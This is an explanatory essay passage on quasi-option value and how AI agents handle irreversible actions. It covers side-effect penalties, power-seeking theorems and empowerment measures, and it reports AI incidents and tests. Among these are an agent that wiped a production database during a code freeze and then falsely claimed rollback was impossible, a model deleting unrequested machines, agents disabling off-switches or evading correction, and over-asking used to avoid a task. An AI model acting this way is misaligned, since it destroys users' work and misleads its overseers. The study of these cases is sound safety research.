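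The same arithmetic gives the value of that learning. Suppose the valley authority knows everything that lives in the valley but is unsure whether wilderness matters for its own sake, and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it does. The payoffs are the same as before. If moral argument will settle the question before the second choice, the quasi-option value is again 3.5, so the authority should wait.

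Moral arguments rarely settle a question so neatly. If a year of debate would move the probability only to 22 or 28 percent, the authority would develop the valley either way, because leaving it wild would be worth less than 6. The debate would therefore have no quasi-option value.

The calculation also requires a common scale for different moral theories. Suppose the agent in the archive example is now unsure which of two theories is right. The first has a 95 percent probability and rates deletion at 10, and the second rates it at −100. Deleting now is then worth 4.5 and waiting for an answer is worth 8.55, so the agent waits. If the agent divided the second theory's ratings by ten, deleting now would be worth 9 and waiting would still be worth 8.55, so it would delete the archive. The decision depends on the scale, and it isn't obvious which scale is correct.

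Even if people make moral progress, leaving a decision until later is worth much less if whoever then makes it ignores that progress. Some writers argue that humanity should concentrate on avoiding extinction now and leave difficult moral questions to future generations, who will understand them better. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that this works best if thoughtful, altruistic people who are willing to change their minds control the future, but those people would probably have avoided most of the bad outcomes anyway.

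The valley authority faces the same difficulty if a different government will make the second choice. If there is only a 40 percent chance that the new government will act on what people have learned, and it will otherwise develop the valley, the quasi-option value falls from 3.5 to 1.4. The authority should then develop the valley now, because 1.4 is less than the 3 lost by waiting.

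## Whose options an AI agent keeps open

An AI agent that deletes an archive with no backup takes a choice away from both itself and the owner. Other actions affect their options differently. If the agent moves the only copy to a drive that only it can open, it can still restore or delete the files later, but the owner can't. If it makes the archive permanently read-only, the files stay as they were, but the owner can no longer edit or delete them. If it leaves a working copy where the owner can reach it, the owner keeps every option, including deletion.

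An instruction to keep options open could therefore mean preserving the agent's own later choices, the state of the world, or people's choices. Researchers have built agents that pursue each of these aims, and an agent that does well on one can do badly on another.

### An objective that arrives later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an agent that starts work before it knows its true objective. A person reveals the objective at some later step, and the agent can learn nothing about it before then. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of possible orders before any customer arrives.

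Until the agent receives its true objective, it earns the average value of its actions across the possible objectives. Afterward, it pursues the true objective as well as it can from the state it has reached. Turner and colleagues prove that a plan's value is the sum of the values from these two periods. The second value depends on the state's average optimal value, which is the probability-weighted average of the best the agent could achieve from there under each possible objective.

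If the agent reached the same state but never learned the objective, it could do no better than maximize the average objective, as with the mean utility function. The quasi-option value at a state s is therefore

E[V<sub>R</sub>(s)] − V<sub>M</sub>(s)

Here R is a possible objective, M is the average of the possible objectives, and V(s) is the most an agent in state s can achieve under the objective in the subscript.

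Suppose a kitchen robot expects a customer to order either soup or pie, with equal probability. The right dish is worth 10 to the customer and the wrong one is worth 2. The robot could also make a stew worth 9 whichever dish the customer orders, but only if it starts immediately.

| Before the order arrives | Average of the best achievable values | Best value under the average objective | Quasi-option value |
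|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vegetables uncut | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Start the soup | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Start the stew | 9 | 9 | 0 |

If starting the soup early saved time worth 3, it would be worth 9 in total, so the robot should still wait. If it saved time worth 5, the robot should start the soup. The stew leaves nothing to choose but still has a high average optimal value, so a high score doesn't always mean an agent has kept its options open.

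The timing of the news matters too. If the person has a fixed probability p of revealing the objective at each step, the agent should act until then as if each state were worth

(1 − p) × M(s) + p × E[V<sub>R</sub>(s)]

where M(s) is the average immediate reward in that state. The agent also discounts the future more heavily, by an extra factor of 1 − p per step. When p is 50 percent, the two terms have equal weight. When p is 1 percent, the immediate reward has 99 times the weight of the average optimal value.

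In this model, the agent cannot affect when the person reveals the objective. A real agent might be able to delay or prevent a correction. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own ability to pursue future objectives might stop people from correcting it, or move so far away that they could no longer easily reach it.

### Relative reachability

Before this model, researchers tried to make agents similarly cautious by adding a penalty to their reward. The penalty was meant to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room because its reward did not account for vases.

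A simple method rewards the agent for remaining able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, explain why this fails when the task is irreversible. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so it loses that entire reward whatever else it does, and setting the kitchen on fire would bring no further penalty.

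Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a finer measure, relative reachability, in 2018. It considers every state the agent might want to reach, not just the starting state. For each one, it compares the number of steps n that the agent would now need with the number n′ it would need from a baseline state, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. When actions have predictable results, the penalty for each target state is

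max(0, γ<sup>n′</sup> − γ<sup>n</sup>)

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a state is two steps away from the baseline. If the agent's action puts it five steps away, the penalty is 0.81 − 0.59, or 0.22. If the action makes the state unreachable, the penalty is 0.81. The measure therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, and a robot that has already broken the eggs still has a reason not to burn down the kitchen.

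### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with objectives. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary objectives, which can be random, and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Scale(s)

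The symbols have the following meanings:

- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, according to the objective the designers wrote.
- Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve under auxiliary objective i if it took action a now and then pursued that objective.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Scale(s) adjusts for the units of the auxiliary objectives, for example by adding up what the agent could achieve under them after doing nothing.

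The idea is that a broken machine or a floor covered in paint makes many objectives harder to achieve, probably including the correct one. The designers don't have to know which objective is correct.

The formula penalizes increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases, even though a more capable agent could also serve the correct objective better. Penalizing increases discourages the agent from evading shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off unless it acts. Hiding from them would raise its ability to pursue almost any objective, compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

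The penalty also differs from quasi-option value in that it does not depend on expected learning. An agent with a fixed λ continues to hold back even if nobody will ever correct its objective, because its designers made caution part of what it maximizes. This avoids some of the problem of fully updated deference, but the agent may pass up an irreversible action worth taking.

### What to compare an action with

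Both methods need a baseline, and each of the obvious choices can give the agent a bad incentive.

| Baseline | Comparison | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | The agent interferes with ordinary changes that it did not cause |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from disposal, collects its reward, and then throws the vase away |
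| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step | The agent leaves a door open on its way out, and the wind knocks over a vase |

In the last case, the agent must open the door to do its task, and it is penalized for the vase as soon as it does. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had followed the baseline from the start. Turner and colleagues preferred the stepwise version because it removes the incentive to throw the vase away again.

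An agent that preserves the world as it is can interfere with people's choices. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a customer eats any dish that reaches the end of the belt, making every future task involving that dish impossible. They found that an agent rewarded for its ability to do future tasks, with no baseline for comparison, took the sushi off the belt. Adding a baseline solved the problem, because the agent was no longer rewarded for keeping tasks possible that would have become impossible if it had not intervened.

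### Results in small worlds and larger ones

Turner and colleagues tested their method, attainable utility preservation, in five gridworlds, simple simulations on a small grid. In one, the agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody could get it out. In another, it could disable its own off-switch. Their method produced the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary agent did so in two. Relative reachability failed two tests, including the off-switch test, although Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used their baseline and penalized all changes. A version of their method that didn't plan ahead also disabled the switch. Random auxiliary objectives worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate test.

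Krakovna and colleagues compared their newer future-task method with the simple reversibility reward. Agents given the reversibility reward avoided breaking a vase when they could easily go around it, but the reward had no effect when the task required irreversible moves. In a puzzle with three boxes, agents caused three side effects per attempt with either the reversibility reward or no extra reward. With a neural-network version of the future-task method, they caused about one.

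Gridworlds have so few states that an agent can examine them all. SafeLife is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, reports that agents earned high rewards but tended to cause large side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary objective that the agent generated from random exploration. They measured how much the agent disturbed green cells, which its reward ignored, and compared this with the disturbance caused by an agent trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

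| Task | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, with few green cells nearby | 28 percent | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75 percent | Similar |
| Create gray cells, with more green cells nearby | 63 percent | Lower |
| Create gray cells while other cells appear at random | 39 percent | 11 percent higher |

A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than this method on the second and third tasks, but also earned less reward. On the last task, where the world changes by itself, the agent with this cruder penalty usually earned nothing. Turner and colleagues' own agent stopped moving when they made its penalty strong enough.

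These tests mostly measured damage that the researchers had chosen in advance. The 2022 paper on delayed objectives came closer to testing whether the penalty preserves quasi-option value. Turner and colleagues gave agents a new objective halfway through a 20-step task and scored them on the whole task. Across 1,000 random objectives, the penalized agent beat the ordinary one 78 percent of the time in the crate world. In a world where the danger was bumping into a person, it won only 49 percent of the time, though its average score was slightly higher.

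This work began with simple agents that had few possible actions, but researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a similar penalty but replaces the auxiliary objectives with scores from several weaker overseers.

### When keeping options means taking them

An agent that expects to learn more may want resources it would otherwise have no use for. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to plan.

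Suppose the assistant will learn tomorrow whether the manager wants a room in the morning or the afternoon, and thinks both are equally likely. The right slot is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Booking one now is worth 5 on average. Booking both and releasing the wrong one tomorrow is worth 10, so holding both has a quasi-option value of 5. If the assistant already knew what the manager wanted, it would have no reason to book the second slot.

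The extra booking may cause another team to lose its meeting. If the assistant's possible objectives included that team's interests, and the loss was more than 5, it would book only one slot. Otherwise, the same reasoning that makes an agent careful with its user's files can lead it to book more rooms than it needs, even when other people need them.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues (2021), proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most objectives make it optimal to seek power by keeping a range of options available. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by average optimal value, leaving out the current step because the agent can't change it. The work is also a chapter of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

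In a simple case, an agent can go left, where it will shut down, or right, where it can choose among three other final states. Only the final state matters. If an objective ranks shutdown first, swapping shutdown's value with that of any state on the right produces an objective that favors going right. There are three such swaps, so the objectives that favor going right outnumber those that favor going left by three to one. With 99 states on the right, the ratio would be 99 to one.

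In the theorem, the agent knows its objective and only an outside observer is uncertain about it. The tendency is stronger if the agent is uncertain too. Suppose each final state's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent will learn these values before its final choice. On average, shutdown is worth 0.5 and the best of the three states on the right is worth 0.75, so the agent should go right every time, instead of three times in four. If it would never learn the values, every state would be worth 0.5 and it would have no reason to prefer either side, so the entire 0.25 advantage of going right is quasi-option value.

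The theorem covers only agents that choose optimally in a world with finitely many states and actions, and it requires the larger set of options to contain something like a copy of the smaller one. A later chapter of Turner's dissertation extends the result to many agents that don't choose optimally. But "most objectives" is a count of possible objectives, which training may not be equally likely to produce. Turner and colleagues caution that treating a reward function as an agent's goal can be misleading, because rewards in training may simply reinforce whatever computations led to them.

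In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches narrower conclusions by asking what an agent would choose if its desires were random. In a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. The only biases Gallow finds are toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving the agent's current desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later.

The first bias can be small. Suppose an agent can choose a certain outcome or either of two coin tosses, each between two other outcomes, and its desires for all five outcomes follow the same normal distribution. The certain outcome is the best choice about 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent without the bias. The second bias is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational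 without preserving its goals.

The third bias is consistent with Turner's result. But Gallow finds no general bias toward self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed among the things that almost any advanced agent would pursue. For example, an agent with random desires would tend to avoid shutdown when staying on gave it more choices, but not simply because it would survive. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

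Gallow's argument weakens the claim that nearly any agent would seize resources, but it doesn't remove the scheduling assistant's reason to book both rooms. That reason comes from a particular objective and a particular expectation of learning, both of which an agent with random desires lacks.

### Enlarging people's choices

Designers could instead reward an agent for increasing what people are able to do. One measure of this is empowerment, or how much information a person's actions carry about the state that follows. In a predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach four states has two bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach only one has none.

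*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward, so that the assistant can help without knowing what the person wants. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors in front of someone whose destination it doesn't know. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. The robot can give the person every useful choice by opening one of those two and the remaining door, while a robot that guessed the destination might open the wrong one.

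A simulation compared an assistant that inferred a person's goal with one that maximized the person's empowerment. Heavy blocks trapped the person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. The goal-inferring assistant always succeeded when it considered only two possible goals and one was correct. When it considered every space a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time, because it sometimes moved a block onto the true goal. The assistant that maximized empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for the best goal-inferring assistant.

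Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an automated copilot. To save computing time, they replaced empowerment with a rougher measure based on how widely the craft's possible future positions varied. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent of the time with one trained without the measure. They said the copilot trained with the measure made parts of the task easier, though they did not report a clear increase in control.

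When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere and a landed one can't. This preserved the pilot's options but prevented the pilot from using them. Counting reachable states also ignores which states people care about. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent replaced one possibility with another, empowerment could stay the same even if the lost possibility was valuable.

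### When people's choices conflict

An AI assistant that gives its user more choices can leave other people with fewer. Yang and colleagues tested this in 400 randomly generated gridworlds, each with an assistant, a user and a bystander. They trained some assistants to expand the user's choices and others to infer the user's goal, then measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

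| What the assistant can do | Trained to enlarge the user's choices | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43 percent | 49 percent |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56 percent | 61 percent |
| Move any box | 31 percent | 58 percent |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 percent | 96 percent |

Without being told to obstruct the bystander, some assistants blocked a path while arranging boxes for the user, and one left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The goal-inferring assistants often froze the bystander, perhaps because they treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistants had less reason to do so because their estimates of the user's choices already assumed that the bystander would move around. A more powerful assistant was therefore not always worse for the bystander.

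Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation could miss this kind of harm. If a door still opens from time to time, the room behind it remains reachable, even though the bystander may no longer influence when it opens. Both methods would show little change if they measured only which states remain reachable or what the assistant itself can still achieve.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They examined 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's influence. The combined reward increased that influence in 52 percent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The assistant also had to know what actions the bystander could take, which may be unrealistic when many strangers share a space.

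Adding the two scores gives equal weight to each bit of empowerment, which is a judgment about fairness. Moving a box so that a trapped person can reach two places instead of one adds one bit, as does giving someone 1,024 places to go instead of 512. Designers could give more weight to people with few choices, but Yang and colleagues point out that there is no established answer to whom an assistant should put first.

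## How deployed AI agents handle irreversible actions

Language-model agents now routinely delete files, send email and make purchases, so they often have to choose whether to delete an archive or ask its owner first. Some have chosen badly, and developers have since published rules for such cases and tests of how their models behave.

### Deletions that went wrong

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the production database, the live copy that holds real records. The engineer Vanlightly recounts that this happened during a code freeze, after Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything. Asking first would have given the agent no new information, because Lemkin had already ruled out any changes.

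The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data was gone. According to Fortune (2025), it said that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback did work. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know the recovery options. An owner who believed the agent would have had no reason to try a rollback, so the loss would have been permanent in practice.

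A year later, OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a different mistake, made by Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models released that July. A user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, identified by name, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. When Sol couldn't find them where it searched, it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

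Asking the user which machines to delete would probably have prevented the damage. Sol had evidence that something was wrong, and the user knew the answer, which would have changed what Sol did. Waiting for it therefore had positive quasi-option value and would have delayed the cleanup only briefly.

The day after OpenAI published that report, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer lost files from a home directory, which holds a user's personal files. The AI Incident Database records that a secondary agent assigned to review work ran a command to delete the folder and that Shumer stopped it partway through. Other developers reported that Sol had deleted whole production databases, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*.

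OpenAI investigated cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said that in most of them the model was trying to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the home directory is, and deleted the home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). The users had typically given the agent full access and switched off its usual protections. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI considered such deletions extremely rare but accepted that they should not happen even in full-access mode.

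The agents that made these deletions were mistaken about what they were deleting, not unsure what users wanted. An agent that is sure a folder is temporary expects to learn nothing by asking before it deletes the folder, so it puts the quasi-option value of waiting at zero, however large the loss turns out to be. A confirmation request would have helped only if it showed the exact folder and someone read the request carefully.

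### Undo and backups

A backup can limit the damage even when the agent does not know it is making a mistake. Suppose the archive in the earlier example has a backup, which reduces the loss from deleting files the owner needs from 100 to 5. Deleting immediately is then worth 9.25 on average, compared with 8.55 for asking first. Asking is better only if that loss is greater than 19.

The backup also has to work. If restoration failed more than about 15 percent of the time, and each failure lost the full 100, the agent should still ask. An agent that wrongly assumed a backup existed would delete the files and get only 4.5 on average. The Replit agent made the opposite error of overestimating permanence. That was alarming, but the same error is less dangerous before a deletion because it gives the agent more reason to wait.

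eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recommends backups as a way to recover from a single wrong command. But a backup can't restore work that someone did after making it, such as the unsaved code on the virtual machine. Other actions have no real undo. A recipient may already have read an email, and readers may have copied a published document before its author takes it down. A seller may refund a payment, but the buyer can't count on it.

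Fortune reports that after Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced improvements to rollback, which make mistakes easier to reverse. Replit also separated the databases that developers use for testing from the live ones, so a mistaken deletion during development should destroy only test data. A new planning-only mode lets users discuss changes with the agent, and correct it, before it can make any of them.

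Moving the archive to the trash for a month differs from backing it up because it frees no storage space until someone empties the trash, so the agent is in effect waiting to delete it. The wait is useful if the owner is likely to notice that the files are missing. If nobody will look, the agent frees the space later without having learned anything from the delay.

### What developers tell their models

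In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to take extra care with actions whose effects are "difficult or impossible to reverse", such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and finds that it has deleted all the files. To avoid this, the model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

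The advice about assumptions fits the theory well, because it applies to the actions where an answer could change what the agent does. "Extra care" is harder to classify. It could mean checking a folder's name before deleting it, which is a quick way to learn something, or turning down a gamble that is good on average because the loss would be permanent.

The Model Spec also has a rule that the model should default to inaction when two of the spec's highest-ranking principles conflict. Quasi-option value can't justify this rule, because the rule doesn't depend on learning and applies whether or not anyone will later resolve the conflict. Inaction also isn't always the reversible choice, as the carp example showed.

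OpenAI also wants agents to finish their work. In explaining its approach to the Model Spec, the company says it expects them to fill in details the user left out while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly begins with the broad aim that Claude, the company's model, be exceptionally helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. That aim alone doesn't settle whether Claude should wait for an answer before a risky deletion or abandon the deletion.

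The difference matters most when no answer is coming, for example when the archive's owner is traveling. An agent told to wait only for useful information would then delete the files, for an average gain of 4.5, while an agent told never to delete without approval would keep them. Keeping them gives up that gain to avoid a 5 percent chance of losing 100. A risk-averse person might accept that trade, but quasi-option value doesn't justify it.

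A developer who cares only about expected value might still choose the stricter rule, because the figure of 4.5 relies on the agent's own estimate that the owner has a 5 percent chance of needing the files. If the true chance is more than about 9 percent, keeping them is better. A developer who has seen a model delete a home directory it mistook for a temporary folder has good reason to distrust such estimates.

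### Tests of destructive actions

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that even a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to permanently delete data. OpenAI built a test for this problem after noticing that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's changes. During training, a simulated user edited files while the model was working on them, and OpenAI rewarded the model for not undoing those edits.

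Like attainable utility preservation, this training encourages a model to preserve the user's work whether or not it expects to learn anything. OpenAI also instructed the model in the command-line version of Codex to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. That instruction does depend on learning, since the user's reply can change what the model does next.

The test puts a user's changes and data in the model's way and records whether the model overwrites them while doing a task. The July 2026 results for GPT-5.6 follow, with 1 as the best possible score.

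| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second score is needed because a model that did nothing would never overwrite anything. Sol was slightly worse than its predecessor at avoiding damage and no better on the combined score. OpenAI had previously added prompts urging its models to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without such prompts, so that the model could work more independently.

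A later test also covered payments and messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project-management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and many items looked alike, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, which sets out when a model must stop and get the user's approval, for example before certain purchases. The table shows how often the models caused each kind of harm.

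| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 percent | 7.4 percent | 6.8 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9 percent | 8.4 percent | 1.7 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Destructive action | 2.9 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Overall, including other harms | 18.8 percent | 8.0 percent | 3.4 percent | 3.0 percent |

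The policy reduced Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. The model was the same, so the improvement came from telling it when to ask. Astra made slightly fewer unauthorized transactions without the policy than Sol did with it, which might reflect better judgment about when asking is worthwhile. But OpenAI also trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow confirmation policies. A trained habit of stopping before every purchase could produce the same scores.

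A test could distinguish judgment from rule-following by keeping the action and the stakes the same while changing what the agent could learn. An agent that weighed the value of information would ask the owner only if the owner could reply, and would ask less often as delay became more harmful. An agent following a fixed rule would stop every time. OpenAI's comparison changes the model's instructions instead, so it can't show whether the model is using judgment or following a rule.

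The zeros in the table should also be read with caution, since OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A model that took no destructive action in 300 independent trials could plausibly still have a true rate as high as 1 percent, which would mean frequent losses for an agent that performs many deletions a day. Results also depend heavily on the test. Sol took destructive actions in only 2.9 percent of cases in the simulated workplaces, but its score of 0.83 on the coding test implies far more frequent damage.

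OpenAI also simulated how its models would handle coding work from inside the company. It counted actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, while Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags than Sol at that level of severity or above. But later in September, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

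Some tests count how often agents refuse a task but not how often they ask the user a question. *SABER* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark whose categories include the destruction of files and data, and reports that models rarely refuse before taking an unsafe action. A low refusal rate gives little idea of how often agents would check with the user first, which leaves the task open until the user replies, whereas a refusal ends it.

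### When agents ask too often

Developers don't want agents to ask about everything either. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6 looked for unnecessary requests for confirmation, where the task is clear and no policy requires the model to ask. OpenAI treats these requests as a way of avoiding the task. The test measured how well a second model could detect them from the first model's reasoning, so its results don't show how common they are.

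In the archive example, where a day's delay reduces the value by 1, asking the owner before deleting is worthwhile only if the chance that they need the files is more than about 1 percent. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, deleting immediately is worth about 9.9 and asking is worth about 9, so each request loses about 0.9.

Too many requests can also make the answers less useful, because an owner who approves every request without reading it gives the agent no information. Asking about the original archive, with its 5 percent risk, is then worth only 3.55, the same as deleting it tomorrow without a reply. Deleting it today is worth 4.5, so the request makes the result worse while appearing to add a safeguard.

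Asking can be worthwhile even if the owner doesn't read every request. If the owner reads a random 19 percent of them and answers those correctly, asking about the original archive is about as good as deleting it immediately. But if an agent sends dozens of trivial requests, the owner might read a smaller share and approve the one deletion that mattered. Requiring confirmation only for costly or permanent actions makes this less likely.

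An agent can also reduce the loss from waiting for an answer by doing other work in the meantime. If this lowered the loss from a day's delay from 1 to 0.1, asking would be worthwhile at a risk of about 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Many more deletions would then be worth checking, provided the owner still had time to read the requests.
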